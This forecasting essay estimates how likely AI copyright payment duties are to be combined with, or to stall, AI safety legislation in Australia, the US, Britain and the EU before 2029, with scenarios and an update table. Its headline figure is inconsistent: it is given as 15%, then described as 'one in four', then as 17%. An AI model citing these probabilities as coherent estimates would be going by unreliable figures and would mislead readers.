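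The forecast for Australia goes up because its government plans, on paper, to cover copyright and AI safety in one law. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* reports that the July framework was to bring education, employment, energy, copyright and defence into "a single mandatory structure". After the breach, Albanese added the safety regulator to the same legislation, according to the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*.

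The 15% forecast combines a 25% chance that the safety bill contains a real permission or payment duty when the government introduces it with a 55% chance that it then passes with the duty intact, which gives nearly 14%. The rest allows for the Senate adding the duty to a bill that lacked it.

#### Why the figure could be too low

A forecast of one in four looks low given what the government has said. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* lists "specific policy commitments on copyright protections" as part of the planned standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the same law would require AI companies to compensate Australian creatives. The parliamentary committee then backed both a safety regulator and payment for creators. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes the committee as a Coalition initiative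 with government support.

A combined bill would also have a tactical advantage, because senators who dislike the payment scheme would have to vote against the safety regulator to stop it, only months after the breach. Someone who takes the announcements at face value might put the chance of a combined bill at 60% and its chance of passing intact, if introduced, at 65%, for a forecast of about 40%.

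#### Why it could be too high

In November 2024 an Australian Senate committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk AI (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). It also said that developers should license and pay for copyrighted datasets (iTnews, *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*). The government did not reply until the spring of 2026, when it said it was working with stakeholders "to find solutions" on copyright, Copyright Agency reported. Two years after the recommendations, neither has become law.

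The copyright changes also have no draft text. In November the Digital Creators Coalition noted that the government had released none, and argued that the options under consideration would breach Australia's treaty obligations. Lawyers would need time to answer that objection, which the safety rules don't face. AI companies also want a looser copyright law. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic and others were linking billions of dollars in data centres to a copyright carve-out, and that Labor was split. In September an OpenAI vice-president reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia until it got past the copyright barriers.

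Ministers could most easily avoid the issue by putting safety and copyright in separate bills, or by writing a "copyright standard" that only tells companies to obey existing law. Anyone who expects this might put the chance of a combined bill at 10% and the chance of it passing intact at 45%, which lowers the forecast to about 8%.

The forecasts of 8% and 40% differ almost entirely because of a disagreement about one drafting decision in Canberra. Nobody outside the government has good evidence on that decision yet, and 17% could easily be too low or too high.

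The forecast would be much more likely to come true if it also counted a duty to disclose training data or respect opt-outs. One safety law out of three would already qualify. Before any adjustment, the same method would give a 37.5% chance that each new safety law qualifies, and about a 49% chance that at least one does by the end of 2028. The Australian committee also recommended training-data transparency, and a disclosure rule fits a safety regulator's work better than a royalty does.

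### A safety bill stalled by copyright

Three stalled safety proposals are useful comparisons. Britain postponed and then dropped its short bill on testing models. Australia's government ruled out the economy-wide framework that the Senate committee had wanted. In the United States, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a committee vote planned for before the August 2026 recess.

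Only the British case comes close to meeting the test, because the press reported that ministers had added copyright to the AI bill. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, didn't publicly blame copyright for the delay. According to Stan, Cruz named child safety legislation, not copyright, as the issue he wanted to concentrate on. A disagreement over who should run the safety tests has also held up the Senate talks.

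So the strict count is again none out of three, or 12.5% for each stalled bill after the same correction. The chance that a safety bill stalls for six months at some point before 2029 is about 80% in America, 35% in Australia and 30% in Britain. Multiplying each chance by 12.5% and combining the results gives 17%.

The final figure is lower, at 12%, because the place where a delay is most likely is also the place least likely to blame it on copyright. The estimate for the United States falls from 10% to 2%. Australia's rises from 4% to 8%, since a combined bill would give both creators and AI companies a reason to hold up the safety rules. The estimate is 2% for Britain and less than 1% for the EU.

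Politicians also often don't give the real reason for a delay. A minister whose bill is stuck on royalties will probably say that the government is taking time to get it right. Crowding out could therefore happen without this forecast coming true, and it would be hard to prove from the public record. If the test accepted news reports based on unnamed officials, the estimate would be about 20%.

### Training data as the top worry

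In Australia, 1% of people named creativity and intellectual property as AI's biggest risk in both August 2025 and January 2026. Even if that share doubled every year, it would be just under 8% by the end of 2028.

The forecast is 3% rather than zero because opinion on AI can jump, as it did on data centres, and because the result depends on how pollsters sort answers into categories. A pollster who grouped "they use my data" with "they copy artists" could get 10% without any change in opinion. The category must therefore be about training, and general answers about privacy don't count.

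The own-words condition is important because offering people a list of worries can inflate the result. If a pollster offers ten worries and people pick one at random, each worry gets 10%. A campaign group could commission such a poll next month and have a fair chance of getting the number, but the result would not be evidence that the public had begun to care more.

### Other people's forecasts

Prediction markets and forecasting sites don't seem to have a question on any of these four outcomes, so there are no outside probabilities to compare with the ones here. Lawyers and reporters have published predictions without probabilities. Osborne Clarke expects Britain to watch and perhaps follow other countries rather than lead, which fits a figure of 4%. Giella is more hopeful about Congress and suggests that bipartisan interest in AI might prompt lawmakers to clarify the copyright rules. "Might"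 is compatible with 2%, but most readers would probably take it to mean a higher chance.

A prediction market on the Australian bill would be useful because people close to the drafting could trade on what they know. The wording of the question would matter as much as the price. A market on whether Australia will "pass AI copyright legislation" would pay out if Australia passed a disclosure rule or a new exception without payment, and neither would count for this forecast.

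### Dates that should move the numbers

The table shows what each forecast should become after a given event, if nothing else changes.

| Event | Payment law (now 36%) | Combined law (now 17%) | Stalled bill (now 12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's safety bill, due in early 2027, includes a permission or payment duty | 61% | 56% | 28% |
| The bill has no such duty, or hasn't appeared by mid-2027 | 28% | 4% | 6% |
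| Australia calls its 2028 election before a bill on either subject passes | 10% | 3% | 15% |
| A leading safety bill in the new US Congress includes a payment duty | 51% | 37% | 24% |
| Britain announces a bill applying its permission rule to models trained abroad | 54% | 19% | 14% |
| The European Commission proposes a right to payment by mid-2027 | 42% | 17% | 12% |

The Australian bill matters far more than anything else on the list. The forecasts for a combined law under the bill's two possible outcomes, weighted at one in four and three in four, average to today's 17%. Putting copyright in the safety bill would make both shaping and crowding out more likely, since it would greatly raise the chance of a combined law and more than double the chance that copyright stalls the safety rules.

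The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Senators will almost certainly reintroduce the TRAIN Act and the consent bills, but this is already expected and should not change the forecast. The main safety bill has about a 4% chance of including a duty to pay for training data. If its text is published without one, the combined forecast should fall by at most one percentage point.

In Britain, a House of Lords committee asked the government to publish a final decision on copyright and AI within 12 months. The committee's report came out on 6 March 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse*, so the deadline is March 2027, though ministers aren't bound by it. The launch of the overdue consultation on digital replicas shouldn't change any of these forecasts. A new consultation on training would raise the forecast for the payment law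 by only a point or two, because a British government that started consulting in 2027 would struggle to pass a law by the end of 2028.

The EU review has no deadline that would force a proposal. Even a prompt proposal would raise the forecast by only six points, because Parliament and the member states would have to agree faster than they did on any of the three laws above.

Court rulings should move the payment forecast by two points at most in either direction. A judgment wouldn't itself be a new law, and its political effects would partly cancel out. If the *New York Times* loses to OpenAI on fair use, publishers will press Congress harder, but AI companies will have less reason to accept a licensing scheme. If it wins, Congress could attach a fee to any exception the companies ask for. The losing side would appeal, which could take most of the time left before the end of 2028. In Britain,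 a Court of Appeal ruling for Getty Images against Stability AI could make a new law less necessary.

The effect of a possible Australian class action on the forecast is harder to predict. Shine Lawyers opened an investigation on 20 November into possible claims against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out that a payment scheme would allow training for a price, while claimants in a class action would argue that it should not have happened without consent. A filed claim might push the government to legislate sooner, or give it an excuse to wait for the court. Until the government does one or the other, the filing alone is no reason to change the forecast.

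The next Australian poll that asks people to name AI's biggest risk in their own words could change the forecast for the public's top worry. Another result of 1% would lower the forecast from 3% to 2%. A result of 3% or more would raise it to about 10%, because that would be the first sign of growth.
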